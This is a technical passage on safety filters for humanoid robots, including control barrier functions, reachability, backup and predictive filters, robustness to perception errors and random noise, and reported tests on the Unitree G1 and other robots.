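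A second problem is that the conditions the robot has to meet can conflict. To brake without taking a step, the robot must shift the pressure under its feet forwards. For the Unitree G1, with the value of ω given earlier (3.79 per second), braking at 1.5 m/s² means moving the pressure about 10 cm ahead of the centre of mass. Suppose the front edge of the foot is only 7 cm ahead. The balance constraint then limits braking to about 1.0 m/s², while the constraint that protects the person requires 1.5 m/s². No command meets both, so the quadratic program is *infeasible*, meaning it has no solution. If the robot brakes as hard as its balance allows, it stops 0.33 m from the person. Planning with 1.0 m/s² from the outset would have avoided the conflict, but the robot would have had to start braking 1.0 m from the person.

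Conflicts become common when a filter protects each limb separately. *Dexterous Safe Control for Humanoids in Cluttered Environments* (Chen, Sun and Liu, 2025) describes three causes. Sometimes contact is physically unavoidable, for instance when an obstacle moves towards a robot that has no room to retreat. Sometimes a safe movement exists but the constraints exclude it. For instance, they may require a wrist between two close shelves to move away from both at once, although it could slide out through the opening. Sometimes a constraint requires a hand to retreat faster than the arm can move it in its current pose.

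The usual remedy is to let the command violate a constraint by some amount, called *slack*, and to add a large penalty for the slack to the objective. The program then always has a solution, but the proof no longer applies. Designing constraints that never conflict would preserve the proof, but this soon becomes impractical. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier method that needed over 1,000 seconds for two constraints on a system with four state variables. Their own humanoid tasks involve more than 200 constraints.

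The proof also assumes that the filter checks the command at every instant, whereas a real filter checks at intervals. A robot walking at 1.0 m/s moves 2 cm between checks at 50 Hz and 1 mm at 1,000 Hz. It may pass one check just outside the 0.83 m limit and be inside the limit at the next. *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2021) confirms that meeting the condition only at each check is not sufficient, and adds a margin to cover the time between checks. *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) gives another condition that guarantees safety throughout the interval. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) guarantees only that the robot stays within a slightly enlarged safe set, as long as the errors caused by the interval are small. In *Constrained Whole-Body Tracking for Humanoid Robots*, Morton, Mohnot and Pavone (2026)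 consider the effect negligible at about 1,000 Hz. At about 50 Hz, they warn of noticeable violations and of commands that switch rapidly back and forth near the edge of the safe set.

Finally, the robot may not move as the model predicts. In the aisle model, braking starts at once, but the robot in the example reacts 0.2 s late. If the filter commands full braking at 0.83 m, the robot first walks another 0.20 m and stops only 0.30 m from the person. The engineers can correct for the delay only because they know its length. They subtract 0.2v from h, which moves the last braking point to 1.03 m.

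Small errors in the model are less serious. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows that under disturbances the robot stays in an enlarged version of the safe set. For example, if a disturbance can make h fall at most 0.1 m/s faster than the model predicts, and γ is 10 per second, then h never drops below −0.1/10 = −0.01 m. The robot could come at most 1 cm too close, provided it can still brake as hard as the filter requires. Adding that centimetre to the required distance restores the original guarantee. The next section applies the same idea to errors in perception.

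### Computing the largest safe set

Someone has to find a suitable h, and a cautious choice may rule out states from which the robot could still have stayed safe. *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* instead calculates the largest safe set. Yu's *Safety-Critical Control for Robots* explains it as a game between the controller, which tries to keep the system out of the unsafe set, and the disturbance, which tries to push it in.

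The calculation gives each state x a value V(x), the smallest safety margin the robot will ever have from there on if both sides play perfectly. Let m(x) be the margin at this moment, such as d − 0.5. The computer first sets V(x) = m(x) everywhere. It then works backwards in time, one small step after another, replacing each value with

V(x) = the smaller of m(x) and the best V the controller can secure for the next state.

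When the values stop changing, the states with V(x) ≥ 0 form the safe set. From any other state, the worst disturbance can force a violation whatever the robot does.

For a robot that can only speed up or brake in a straight line, this gives the same limit of 0.83 m at 1.0 m/s. If the model also includes sideways steps, the safe set grows, because the robot may be able to dodge a person when it is too late to stop.

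However, the computer has to store V on a grid that covers every combination of state variables. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) gives the number of points for a grid with 101 values per variable. The last row extends the count to a G1 with 29 joints, whose state consists of 58 joint angles and speeds plus 12 variables for the pelvis's position, orientation and motion.

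| Model | State variables | Grid points |
|---|---|---|
| The aisle: distance and speed | 2 | 10,201 |
| A point on the floor: position and speed in two directions | 4 | about 10⁸ |
| An arm with three joints | 6 | about 10¹² |
| A whole G1 | 70 | about 10¹⁴⁰ |

The six-variable grid takes up several terabytes. No computer will ever store the last grid, since the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Walking adds more computation because the equations change whenever a foot touches or leaves the ground. Each combination of foot contacts is a separate mode, and according to *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (2026), the computation grows with the square of the number of modes. A humanoid has four (both feet on the ground, only the left, only the right, or neither), which multiplies the computation by 16.

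*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) puts the practical limit of grid methods at about five or six state variables. The calculation can be slow even within that limit. In *Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (2026), computing one value function for a small test vehicle took over 115 hours on a powerful computer, even after the researchers made the grid coarser.

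Engineers can do the calculation in advance for a simple model and look up the results while the robot moves. They can also train a neural network to approximate V without a grid. This works for more variables but needs a separate proof that the network does not overestimate V anywhere. Faster hardware also helps. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (2026) presents a solver that runs on a graphics processor within the control loop. But with 101 grid values per variable, a processor a million times faster would allow only three more variables.

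### Keeping a safe manoeuvre available

A *backup filter* relies on one manoeuvre that its designers expect to bring the robot to safety, such as braking to a standstill, so it does not need the largest safe set. Before each nominal command goes to the motors, the filter simulates the robot carrying it out for one step and then starting the manoeuvre. If the robot stays safe throughout the simulation, the filter lets the command through. Otherwise the robot starts the manoeuvre immediately, which is safe because the check at the previous step simulated starting it at this point.

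In the aisle, the filter checks every 20 ms. A robot walking at 1.0 m/s may continue when it is 0.86 m from the person, because it will be at 0.84 m by the next check and can still brake. At that check, continuing for another 20 ms would bring it to 0.82 m, which is too close, so it brakes and stops 0.51 m from the person. The method automatically accounts for the interval between checks and the motors' limits because the simulation includes both.

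A backup manoeuvre can also define the function h in a CBF filter. Ames and colleagues define h(x) as the smallest margin during the manoeuvre if the robot starts it in state x. They show that under mild conditions this is a valid CBF that respects the motor limits. The aisle formula is an example, since d − 0.5 − v²/(2a) is the smallest margin during full braking. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) adapts the idea to a backup controller that updates its command only at intervals.

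A filter that relies on one backup manoeuvre ignores every other escape, so a robot whose backup is braking will stop for a person it could easily have walked around. Even stopping is hard for a humanoid, because it may need several steps to stop and must keep balancing afterwards. The safety proof holds only if the manoeuvre ends in a state that the robot can maintain.

At each step, a *predictive filter* searches for a sequence of future commands rather than relying on one fixed manoeuvre. The sequence starts as close as possible to the nominal command, obeys all constraints and, in the standard version, ends in a state known to be safe. The robot carries out the first command, and the filter searches again. If that search fails, the robot can follow the rest of the previous sequence.

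Looking ahead matters because the CBF condition applies only to the present moment. Morton and colleagues simulated a humanoid walking towards a bar at head height. The robot can avoid it by crouching forwards or by leaning back as in limbo dancing. The backward lean leads to an unstable movement, but both options satisfy the CBF condition at first, so a filter that corrects one command at a time cannot distinguish them.

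Predictive filters need more computing time, and their plans depend on how the surroundings will change. *Layered Safety* (Yamaguchi, Bena et al., 2026) therefore combines both types, using a predictive stage to plan a short safe path and a faster CBF filter to correct each velocity command. Both stages use the same function h, which the software calculates from a map of the floor. Because h is zero at the surface of every obstacle and positive in free space, a single constraint covers all obstacles. The researchers tested the system on four-legged robots and a humanoid, with all sensors and computers on board. Their guarantee assumes that the robot follows the velocity commands accurately.

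### Why humanoid filters use simplified models

That assumption is typical. A model with all 70 state variables would have to include the torque of every motor and the forces under the feet, which change abruptly with every step. Planning with such a model is often too slow. The filter may not be able to set the motor torques anyway, because many robots accept only commands such as "walk forwards at 0.5 m/s". A filter for simple commands also works on different robots without a new model for each.

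*Layered Safety* uses a reduced-order model with three variables: two coordinates for the robot's position on the floor and one for its heading. The commands directly set how fast these variables change. Filters that protect individual limbs often use a *kinematic model*, which includes the joint angles, and therefore the position of every limb, but leaves out masses and forces. The command is a speed for each joint, and the model assumes that the joint reaches that speed instantly.

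When the command is a speed, even h = d − 0.5 becomes a valid CBF, because the command appears in its rate of change. In the aisle, the filter would limit the speed to γ(d − 0.5). For γ = 2 per second, the robot would start slowing down at d = 1.0 m, initially at 2 m/s². The real robot can brake at only 1.5 m/s², but the kinematic model doesn't include this limit.

The simplification therefore moves the difficulty to the layer below. The proof covers a point on the floor or a set of weightless limbs, and it carries over to the robot only if the whole-body controller follows the filtered commands closely enough. When that controller is itself a learned policy, engineers usually have measurements of how well it follows, not a proven limit. (A later section covers SHIELD, a method that learns this gap from data.)

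### What the tests on the Unitree G1 showed

Chen and colleagues designed the Projected Safe Set Algorithm (p-SSA) for situations in which no command meets all constraints. It first finds the smallest total violation that makes the constraints compatible, then finds the command closest to the nominal one that violates them by no more than this amount. Ordinary slack methods combine the violation and the deviation from the nominal command in a single objective, so a badly chosen penalty can trade safety for progress on the task.

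In simulation, the researchers covered the G1 with 19 spheres and added up to 50 obstacles, which made up to 950 sphere-obstacle pairs to check, plus 29 pairs for self-collision. They compared p-SSA with ordinary slack and with a filter that passed on the nominal command when it found no solution. The latter let the robot run into obstacles. Ordinary slack did about as well as p-SSA only after the researchers tuned its penalty for each task.

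An operator moved the real G1's arms in and out of a narrow cabinet and deliberately made risky movements. The filter used a kinematic model of the upper body with 17 joints and treated the pelvis as fixed. The operator wore an Apple Vision Pro headset, which located the operator's hands, the robot and the cabinet. The filter represented the cabinet's walls as flat planes. Chen and colleagues report that p-SSA prevented collisions during several kinds of improper commands, but they give no number of trials or failure rate. The filter had to relax some constraints on the real robot too. They acknowledge that once this happens, they cannot limit the size of the violation, and no safety guarantee holds.

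Morton and colleagues studied the gap between commanded and actual movement. Their system, ConstrainedMimic, works with learned policies that make a humanoid copy a reference motion, such as a human operator's. A first, kinematic filter corrects the reference before it reaches the policy. A second, dynamic filter uses a model that includes masses and forces to correct the motor torques that the policy's output would produce. This second filter prioritizes the forces under the feet, so that correcting an arm disturbs the robot's balance as little as possible.

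Both filters assume that a foot on the ground stays there. When the researchers left this assumption out of the kinematic model, the filter kept the robot's centre of mass above the area between its feet, but its solution lifted the feet off the floor.

The table gives the simulation results for TWIST2, one of the two policies. In the first test, the reference motion made the robot's arms collide with each other. In the second, the robot swung its hand down towards a table in a karate-chop motion. Each number is an average over 100 trials at different speeds.

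| Filters in use | Arms: time in violation | Arms: deepest violation | Chop: time in violation | Chop: deepest violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.6% | 97 mm | 20.6% | 424 mm |
| Kinematic only | 8.5% | 12 mm | 12.6% | 100 mm |
| Dynamic only | 0.35% | 0.5 mm | 0.28% | 0.09 mm |
| Both | 0.02% | 0.03 mm | 0.05% | 0.02 mm |

The kinematic filter produced a safe reference, but the policy overshot it by an average of 10 cm at the worst point of the chop. A proof that covered only the reference would have been correct, but the hand would still have hit the table. The dynamic filter acts after the policy and removed most of this error. With the other policy, SONIC, the dynamic filter was less effective on the chop (violations 3.1% of the time, by up to 6 mm), and the two filters together again did much better (0.29%, 0.25 mm).

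The researchers then repeated the chop on a real G1. The dynamic filter, which had almost sufficed in simulation, allowed small violations during fast movements. They attribute the differences from simulation to delays, noisy measurements and model errors, and conclude that the robot needs both filters. Each filter ran at 1,000 Hz or more on a desktop computer with over 300 constraints, so computing time was not the obstacle.

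The experiment relied on strong assumptions. The researchers gave the filters the shape and position of the table, so the robot did not have to perceive it. For the dynamic filter, they also assumed that both feet stood firmly on flat ground. The filters use slack, so even in theory they make violations unlikely rather than impossible. Correcting the torques can also put the policy into situations that were not in its training.

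The filter did not have to avoid a person in either of these hardware tests, but Morton and colleagues simulated an obstacle moving towards a standing robot. If the model keeps both feet on the ground, the collision can become unavoidable, so the robot has to take a step. They added a second CBF for a point on the floor, which produces a safe walking velocity, and a planner that turns that velocity into steps. They say the combination is safe in most cases but has no firm guarantee.

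Liu and colleagues' filter for operating electrical switches was the only one of the three tested on a G1 that used the robot's own camera. In 12 rounds, the operator reported 10 successful operations, and the robot never operated the wrong switch. If the filter finds no permissible command, the arm stays where it is. Stopping works for a robot that stands still and moves only its arm, but a walking robot cannot stop halfway through a step.

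## What can a filter promise when perception errors have a known limit?

The proofs in the previous section assume that the filter knows the true distance to the person, but a real filter has only the state estimate. Suppose the robot in the aisle allows for its 0.2 s delay and so brakes at an estimated distance of 1.03 m. If the estimate is 0.15 m too long, the person is actually 0.88 m away, and the robot stops 0.35 m from them. If the estimate is 0.50 m too long, the robot touches the person just as it stops. Taiwo and Ekechi found a typical error of about this size when they used a single camera and a map of the ground. In both cases, the robot's log would record a correct stop at 0.50 m.

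A perception error is dangerous when it places the robot deeper inside the safe set than it really is. An error in the opposite direction only makes the robot stop early. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) simulates the dangerous case by always placing the estimate deeper inside the safe set than the true state. In that simulation, an ordinary control barrier function (CBF) filter let the system leave the safe set, while a filter with a large enough margin kept it inside.

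The same thing happened on a real machine in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Singletary and colleagues, 2021). A Segway, a two-wheeled self-balancing vehicle, drove at 1 m/s towards a line it was not supposed to cross, using an onboard camera to estimate its position. With a filter that made no allowance for errors, the estimated position stayed behind the line, but the Segway crossed it after 6.7 seconds.

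### Tightening the condition

The simplest remedy is to subtract a margin from h. Let x be the true state, x̂ the estimate and δ the largest possible distance between them. If h changes by at most L per unit of error, then

h(x) ≥ h(x̂) − Lδ.

*Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader-Follower Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) uses a margin of this form. As long as the right-hand side is zero or more, the true state is safe. The filter must also keep it safe, but it uses the estimated state to predict how h will change, and the same command may have a different effect at the true state.

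Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, therefore tighten the CBF condition itself. Moving all its terms to one side gives

c(x, u) = ∇h(x)·f(x) + ∇h(x)·g(x)u + α(h(x)),

and the robot is safe if c is zero or more at the true state. The filter can calculate c only at the estimate. The difference between the two values has three sources, one for each term. Let L₁, L₂ and L₃ be the fastest rates at which ∇h·f, ∇h·g and α(h) change with the state (their *Lipschitz constants*). Then

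c(x, u) ≥ c(x̂, u) − δ(L₁ + L₂‖u‖ + L₃),

where ‖u‖ is the size of the command. If the filter keeps the right-hand side at zero or above, c can't be negative at the true state. The new condition is

∇h(x̂)·f(x̂) + ∇h(x̂)·g(x̂)u − δ(L₁ + L₃ + L₂‖u‖) ≥ −α(h(x̂)).

A function h for which some command always meets it is a *measurement-robust CBF*. When δ is zero, the ordinary condition returns.

The term with ‖u‖ makes the condition stricter for larger commands. If a robot is unsure of a person's direction, a fast evasive step could bring it closer to them. The term also turns the filter's quadratic program into a second-order cone program, which is slightly harder to solve but still quick for a computer. Cosner and colleagues combined the condition with a backup manoeuvre, and their filter ran 250 times a second on the Segway.

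The theorem promises that a robot that starts in the safe set never leaves it, as long as its commands meet the new condition. It makes these assumptions:

- The error never exceeds δ for any sensor reading the robot can receive in the safe set. (The limit may differ from one reading to another.)
- The model of the robot's motion is exact.
- The engineers know the three rates, or at least upper limits for them.
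- A command that meets the condition always exists, and the filter's output changes smoothly enough with the sensor readings and the estimate.
- The sensor reading determines the state, so two different states never produce the same reading.

The last assumption is easy to overlook. A camera image of a rack looks the same whether or not someone is standing behind it.

### The aisle with an error of 15 cm

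Suppose the robot's estimate of the distance may be wrong by up to 0.15 m, while its speed and its model are exact. In the aisle formula, the distance affects only the term α(h) = γh. The rates L₁ and L₂ are therefore zero for this kind of error, and the tightened condition becomes

u ≤ a(γ(h − 0.15)/v − 1).

This is the original condition with the person 15 cm closer. The same calculation covers delay, because a position that is 0.2 s old is wrong by 0.20 m when the robot walks at 1.0 m/s.

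| Part of the distance | Length |
|---|---|
| Distance the robot must keep | 0.50 m |
| Braking from 1.0 m/s at 1.5 m/s² | 0.33 m |
| Walking during the 0.2 s delay | 0.20 m |
| Largest position error | 0.15 m |
| Total | 1.18 m |

The robot now has to command full braking at an estimated distance of 1.18 m instead of 0.83 m. It will stop between 0.50 and 0.80 m from the person, depending on the error. At half the speed, the required braking distance falls back to 0.83 m, so slowing down can offset both the delay and the error.

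If the speed estimate may also be wrong by 0.1 m/s, the robot has to plan for 1.1 m/s. Braking and delay then take 0.62 m instead of 0.53 m, and the total rises to 1.27 m. All these figures assume that the person stands still. Someone walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s would add 1.39 m. (Safety standards use a similar sum to decide how far away a sensor must detect a person, as a later section explains.)

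### Where the limit comes from

Everything now depends on the 0.15 m. The wheelchair measurements described earlier included an error of 18 cm, which would already break the promise.

Cosner and colleagues compared the Segway's camera with a motion capture system and chose an error limit of 0.4 m. With this margin, both the estimated and the true position stayed behind the line. This was the first hardware test of a measurement-robust CBF, but it covered only one simple manoeuvre. The 0.4 m limit came from a finite set of measurements, so it is an observed upper limit, not a proven one.

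In a simulation, Dean and colleagues trained a program on 800 labelled images to estimate a Segway's position and tilt from camera pictures, and set the error limit δ to 0.2. The Segway tipped out of its safe set with an ordinary filter but stayed inside with the robust one. The largest error during the successful run was 0.201, just over the limit, so the theorem did not strictly apply, although the margin still worked. Dean and colleagues had also estimated the rates L₁, L₂ and L₃ by taking the steepest slope they found on a grid, which could miss a steeper one between the grid points.

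They suggest working backwards from the proof. For a given h, they calculate the largest error that still leaves the filter a permissible command in each state. Engineers can then see how accurate perception must be and where it needs more training data. In their error model, the part caused by noisy training labels shrinks with the square root of the number of nearby examples, so halving it takes four times as many. They also point out that machine learning research usually deals with average errors, while a proof like theirs requires a limit at every point.

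An error limit can also stop holding over time. When a robot tracks its position with a camera and an inertial sensor, the error in its estimate gradually grows until the robot receives a position from outside, such as a satellite fix. Daş (2025) warns in *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* that this growing error can make a safety guarantee meaningless unless the filter allows for it. A warehouse robot could use markers on the racks for the same correction, and its safety margin would have to grow with the distance walked since the last marker.

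### When the robot does not follow the command

Even with perfect perception, the robot may not move as commanded. As the previous section described, a disturbance can push it a limited distance out of the safe set. *Input-to-state safety* gives a bound on this distance for a disturbance of a given size. Engineers can reduce the distance without knowing the size of the disturbance in advance.

Take a kinematic model in which the filter commands the joint speeds v. The actual joint speeds are v + w, where w is the disturbance and W its largest size. The filter adds a term to the ordinary condition:

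∇h·v ≥ −αh + ‖∇h‖²/ε.

Here α is a fixed number, ‖∇h‖ is the steepness of h, and ε is a positive number that the engineers choose. The disturbance can lower the rate of change of h by at most ‖∇h‖W. Together, the added term and the disturbance therefore change it by

‖∇h‖²/ε − ‖∇h‖W,

which is never less than −εW²/4, whatever the steepness. It follows that h never drops below −εW²/(4α) if it starts above that value. A smaller ε gives a smaller possible violation.

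For a point on the floor that approaches an obstacle, ‖∇h‖ is 1. With α = 10 per second, ε = 10 and a disturbance of up to 0.2 m/s, the point can come at most 1 cm too close. Without the added term, it could come 2 cm too close. With ε = 2, it can't come too close, but without a disturbance it stops 5 cm earlier than necessary.

*Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to TOCABI, a humanoid with 33 joints that is 1.8 m tall and weighs about 100 kg. The filter corrects the joint speeds from a kinematic controller. A second controller, which accounts for masses and foot forces, then calculates the torques. The disturbance w represents all the error between the filtered speeds and the actual movement. Both layers run 2,000 times a second.

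The researchers made every part of the simulated robot 20% heavier than in the controller's model, then commanded both hands to follow circles that passed through the robot's trunk. Without a filter, the left hand went more than 5 cm into the trunk. An ordinary CBF filter still allowed about half of the collisions at every α tested between 1 and 50 per second. So did a filter that acted only in the torque layer. With the extra term and ε = 10, there were no collisions for α up to 30. Above that, the commands began to jitter near the boundary and collisions returned. The filter also kept the feet apart during sideways steps; without it, they overlapped by more than 3 cm.

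The real robot weighed 102 kg, although its model assumed 96 kg. In one test, it balanced on one leg while the filter kept each hand within 62 cm of its shoulder, so that the arms could not overextend. When the researchers switched off the calculated torques and left only the spring-like control of the joints, the robot fell, so the filter alone would not have kept it upright.

In another test, an operator steered the arms to move paper cups past a small box and repeatedly moved the right hand towards the box. With ε = 30, the filter kept the hand clear in all four attempts. With ε = 50, the hand came too close in all three attempts, and the spheres that represented the hand and the box overlapped by up to 8 cm. The sphere around the box was larger than the box, so an overlap did not necessarily mean contact.

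Lee and colleagues started from cautious settings and tuned them, rather than calculating ε from a measured limit on the disturbance. The theory guarantees a limit on the violation, but the test with ε = 50 shows that this limit can be too large to protect anyone. The robot also located the box from printed markers, so the test covers tracking errors far better than perception errors.

### What large margins cost

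A margin applies on every side of the robot. With perfect perception, a humanoid 0.5 m wide needs a 0.70 m doorway to pass through with 10 cm to spare on each side. A position error of up to 0.15 m raises this to 1.00 m, which rules out many ordinary doors. With the Segway's limit of 0.4 m, the robot would need 1.50 m. A safe path may well exist, but the filter can't confirm it, so the robot stops in front of the door.

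*Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty* (2026) demonstrates this with a simulated drone in wind. A filter designed for the worst possible wind stopped the drone in front of a gap it could have passed through, with a smallest safety margin of 0.42 m. A second filter estimated the actual wind during the flight and let the drone through, but the smallest margin was 0.04 m, which left little room for a gust that the estimate had not yet caught up with.

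*Confidence-Adaptive Lipschitz-Managed Control Barrier Functions for Risk-Aware Control*, a Delft University of Technology thesis by van Dolderen, proposes a similar compromise for perception errors, called CALM-CBF. An ordinary robust filter sets its margin by multiplying the largest error by the highest sensitivity anywhere in the safe set. CALM-CBF adapts the margin to how confident the estimate is and how sensitive the safety constraint is at that moment.

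In the aisle example, an error of 0.1 m/s in the robot's speed changes h by about 9 cm at 1.0 m/s, but by only 4 cm at 0.3 m/s. A robot that approaches a doorway slowly therefore needs less margin for the same error, and it may also get a better view of the door frame. Van Dolderen reports that the method improves the robot's performance and keeps the safety guarantee. But the guarantee now also depends on the confidence value, because if that value is high when the estimate is wrong, the margin shrinks while the error grows.

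A related method, *ATOM-CBF*, widens the margin when sensor readings look unfamiliar. In simulation, it kept a car with lidar and a four-legged robot with a camera safe. A later section discusses whether a robot can reliably recognise unfamiliar situations. In both methods, the margin has to change gradually. If it jumps, the corrected command may jump too, which could disturb a humanoid's balance.

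### Filters that build their constraints from sensor data

The tests so far used a line, a wall or a box with markers. In a real room, the filter has to build h from whatever obstacles the sensors detect. VLPSA, the robot arm filter by Wilkinson and colleagues, does this while the arm moves. It uses camera and lidar data to mark the cells of a three-dimensional grid as occupied or free, then solves Poisson's equation. The solution is zero on every surface and positive in free space, so it can serve as h.

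The filter checks this function at hundreds of points on the arm. To cover the gaps between the points, it treats every obstacle as slightly larger. When the arm picks up an object, the software adds points around that object. It uses a coarse grid with 3 cm cells for the whole workspace and a fine grid with 1 cm cells where the task takes place. Each update takes 8.5 ms, compared with 262 ms for a fine grid everywhere.

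The researchers applied the filter to a VLA's output in 1,600 simulated episodes with obstacles near the objects or in the arm's path. The table also includes VLSA, an earlier filter that protects only the gripper and avoids only the obstacle it ranks as most likely to cause a collision.

| | No filter | VLSA | VLPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes without a collision | 23.1% | 73.0% | 91.2% |
| Task completed | 49.1% | 68.1% | 55.5% |
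| Task completed without a collision | 18.3% | 54.4% | 52.1% |

VLPSA had about a third as many collisions as VLSA but did not safely complete more tasks. The VLA often kept reaching for something that the filter blocked it from touching.

Collisions still occurred in almost 9% of the episodes, even though the simulated sensors had no noise. Wilkinson and colleagues name three causes: obstacles that no camera captured, objects that slipped in the gripper, and simulated contacts that disrupted the speed control the proof relies on. Without the protection of held objects, the share of episodes without a collision fell to 76.7%.

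They then tested a real Franka arm that had been trained, with no obstacles present, to put a banana in a bowl. In an unfamiliar, cluttered scene, the unfiltered policy hit several objects. With the filter, the arm completed the task without touching them. In a longer run, it completed the task twice while a person and a ball kept entering its workspace. These tests are demonstrations and do not provide an estimate of the failure rate.

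The software updated h 40 times a second, and a hand moving at 2 m/s travels 5 cm between updates. A fast enough obstacle would also require the arm to retreat faster than it can move.

Two processing steps need particular care around people. The software deletes all readings within a few centimetres of the robot's arm to avoid treating the arm as an obstacle. This deletes no obstacles if they all start farther away, but a person's fingers already resting on the arm could disappear from the map. The software also clears a box around the object the arm should pick up, and a hand inside that box would probably disappear.

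The electrical switching filter by Liu and colleagues instead relies on a fixed model of the scene, built from about 900 images that the G1 recorded while standing still. The software fitted boxes to the two switches and the walls, using image regions that someone had selected. It then removed the box around the switch the operator wanted to use and kept the tool 5 cm away from the others. Because the arm's lag was small, as described earlier, nearly all of the 5 cm remained for errors in the boxes. But the boxes were not updated during the task, so the model would not have included a colleague who reached for the panel.

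In 11 of the 12 rounds, the arm withdrew automatically when the operator steered it towards the wrong switch. In the other round, the tool moved past the edge of a box, and the software could no longer calculate a valid constraint. The software had no limit on how long the arm could wait, so the arm stood still for 61 seconds until the operator sent it back by hand.

In simulations, a robot tried to press a pushbutton using an outdated model. It still pressed the button when the panel had moved by 3 cm. When the panel had turned by 5°, the robot missed the button but touched nothing it shouldn't have. These two cases don't show that an outdated model would never cause harm.

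### How noise and delay affect filters in simulation

SPARK, introduced in the first section, is a toolkit for comparing safety filters on the same simulated humanoid. In *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters*, Ghosh, Sow and Zhang (2026) left the simulated G1 and its surroundings unchanged but altered the distances that reached the filters. In one series they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to 0.10 m, and in another they delayed the information by up to ten simulation steps.

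The filters included a CBF filter, a potential-field filter that pushes the robot away from anything nearby, and the safe set algorithm, which uses a safety index to choose safe commands.

| Filter | With noise | With delay |
|---|---|---|
| Potential field | many more collisions, even with little noise, and poorer task performance | fewest collisions |
| CBF | fairly stable | close to most of the others |
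| Safe set algorithm | fewer collisions than without noise | most collisions at the longest delay |

The potential-field filter was the least robust to noise and the most robust to delay, so testing only one of these would have given a misleading ranking. The safe set algorithm unexpectedly improved under noise, but this may be chance, since each run took hours and the researchers could repeat only a few. Ghosh and colleagues call these results preliminary, and they tested only one task with stationary obstacles.

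Normally distributed noise also has no upper limit, so it violates the first assumption of the measurement-robust theorem. With a standard deviation of 0.10 m, a margin of 0.30 m is large enough for 99.87% of measurements, since only overestimates of distance are dangerous. Over 2,000 steps, the error for each pair of robot part and obstacle would still exceed the margin two or three times on average.

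### People missing from the estimate

A larger safety margin can't compensate for a missed detection. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) explicitly requires perception to identify an unsafe region before the robot enters it.

A CBF filter can at least guard against hidden people by keeping the robot out of unseen space. *Time-Varying Soft-Maximum Barrier Functions for Safety in Unmapped and Dynamic Environments* (2024) places a long, rounded zone behind each point the lidar detects, extending to the edge of the sensor's range. The robot has to stay out of all these zones. *Time-Varying Soft-Maximum Control Barrier Functions for Safety* (2023) places similar zones along the edges of a 100° field of view, so the robot can't move sideways into unseen space.

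These zones don't help if the software fails to detect a person standing in full view, because the map then marks their position as free. In the aisle, the filter would have no distance to compare with the 1.18 m, so it would pass on the command to keep walking.

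## What can be promised when errors are random?

The margins described so far assume that the error never exceeds some limit, but normally distributed noise has no limit. About one reading in 3.5 million overstates the distance by more than five standard deviations. At 100 independent readings a second, that happens about once every ten hours. Engineers can still promise a probability of staying safe, but only over a limited time.

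### Why certainty fails over unlimited time

Cosner, Culbertson and Ames (2024) give a simple example in *Bounding Stochastic Safety*, put here in metres. A point has to stay within 1 m of a mark. At each step, the controller can send the point anywhere, but a random error with a standard deviation of 1 m then shifts it. Even if the controller aims straight at the mark, which is the best command, the point lands more than 1 m away about 32% of the time. It has only about a 2% chance of staying within the limit for ten steps in a row.

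Lowering the risk at each step only delays failure. If a robot has a one-in-a-million chance of leaving the safe set at each step and takes 100 steps a second, it will leave after a little under three hours on average. In *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions*, Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025) state the general rule that if disturbances have no upper limit, the robot will eventually leave the safe set with probability 1.

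A 2021 theorem wrongly guaranteed safety with probability 1, for all time, for any robot that met a certain control barrier function (CBF) condition under random disturbances. *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (Clark and Fan, 2023) lists five later papers that used the theorem and refutes it with the example of an uncontrolled particle that moves at random. Let h be the particle's position, with positive positions safe. The particle meets the condition because the condition restricts only the average change of h, which is zero here. Yet if the particle starts at the edge of the safe set, it has a 50% chance of being outside the set at any given later moment.

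So and colleagues also prove that a stricter kind of CBF guarantees safety with probability 1. But if the noise stays equally strong near the edge of the safe set, the controller has to apply a force that grows without limit as h approaches zero, which no motor can produce.

### Limiting the risk over K steps

The usual promise is therefore about the *K-step exit probability*, the probability that the robot leaves the safe set at least once during the next K control steps, even if it later returns.

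To limit this probability, the filter uses a *stochastic CBF condition*:

expected value of h at the next step ≥ α × current h,

where α is now a fixed number between 0 and 1. The expected value is the average over all possible disturbances, given everything that has happened so far. A larger α is stricter because it lets h fall more slowly. At 100 steps a second, α = 0.90 roughly corresponds to γ = 10 per second in the aisle example, and α = 0.99 to γ = 1.

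The condition restricts the average, but h can fall further in any single step. Cosner and colleagues limit the combined effect with Freedman's inequality, a theorem about random processes. Let h₀ be the value of h at the start, and let

r = α^K h₀/D and s = Kσ²/D².

Then the K-step exit probability is at most

e^r × (s/(r + s))^(r + s).

The bound rests on three assumptions:

- The robot starts inside the safe set, and the filter finds a command that meets the condition at every step.
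- In a single step, h never ends up more than D below its expected value.
- The variance of the next h, given everything that has happened so far, never exceeds σ².

The disturbances don't have to follow a normal distribution, and their distribution may change over time as long as both limits hold. But the second assumption is still a worst-case limit, because it requires that h never fall more than D below its expected value in a single step. Normally distributed noise violates this limit, so engineers need a physical reason to assume it holds.

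Suppose that D is 5 cm, σ is 1 cm and K is 10. The bound then depends on how much room the robot has at the start:

| h at the start | Bound with α = 0.90 | Bound with α = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.17 m | 37% | 1.2% |
| 0.30 m | 8.5% | 1 in 26,000 |
| 0.50 m | 0.5% | 1 in 1.1 billion |

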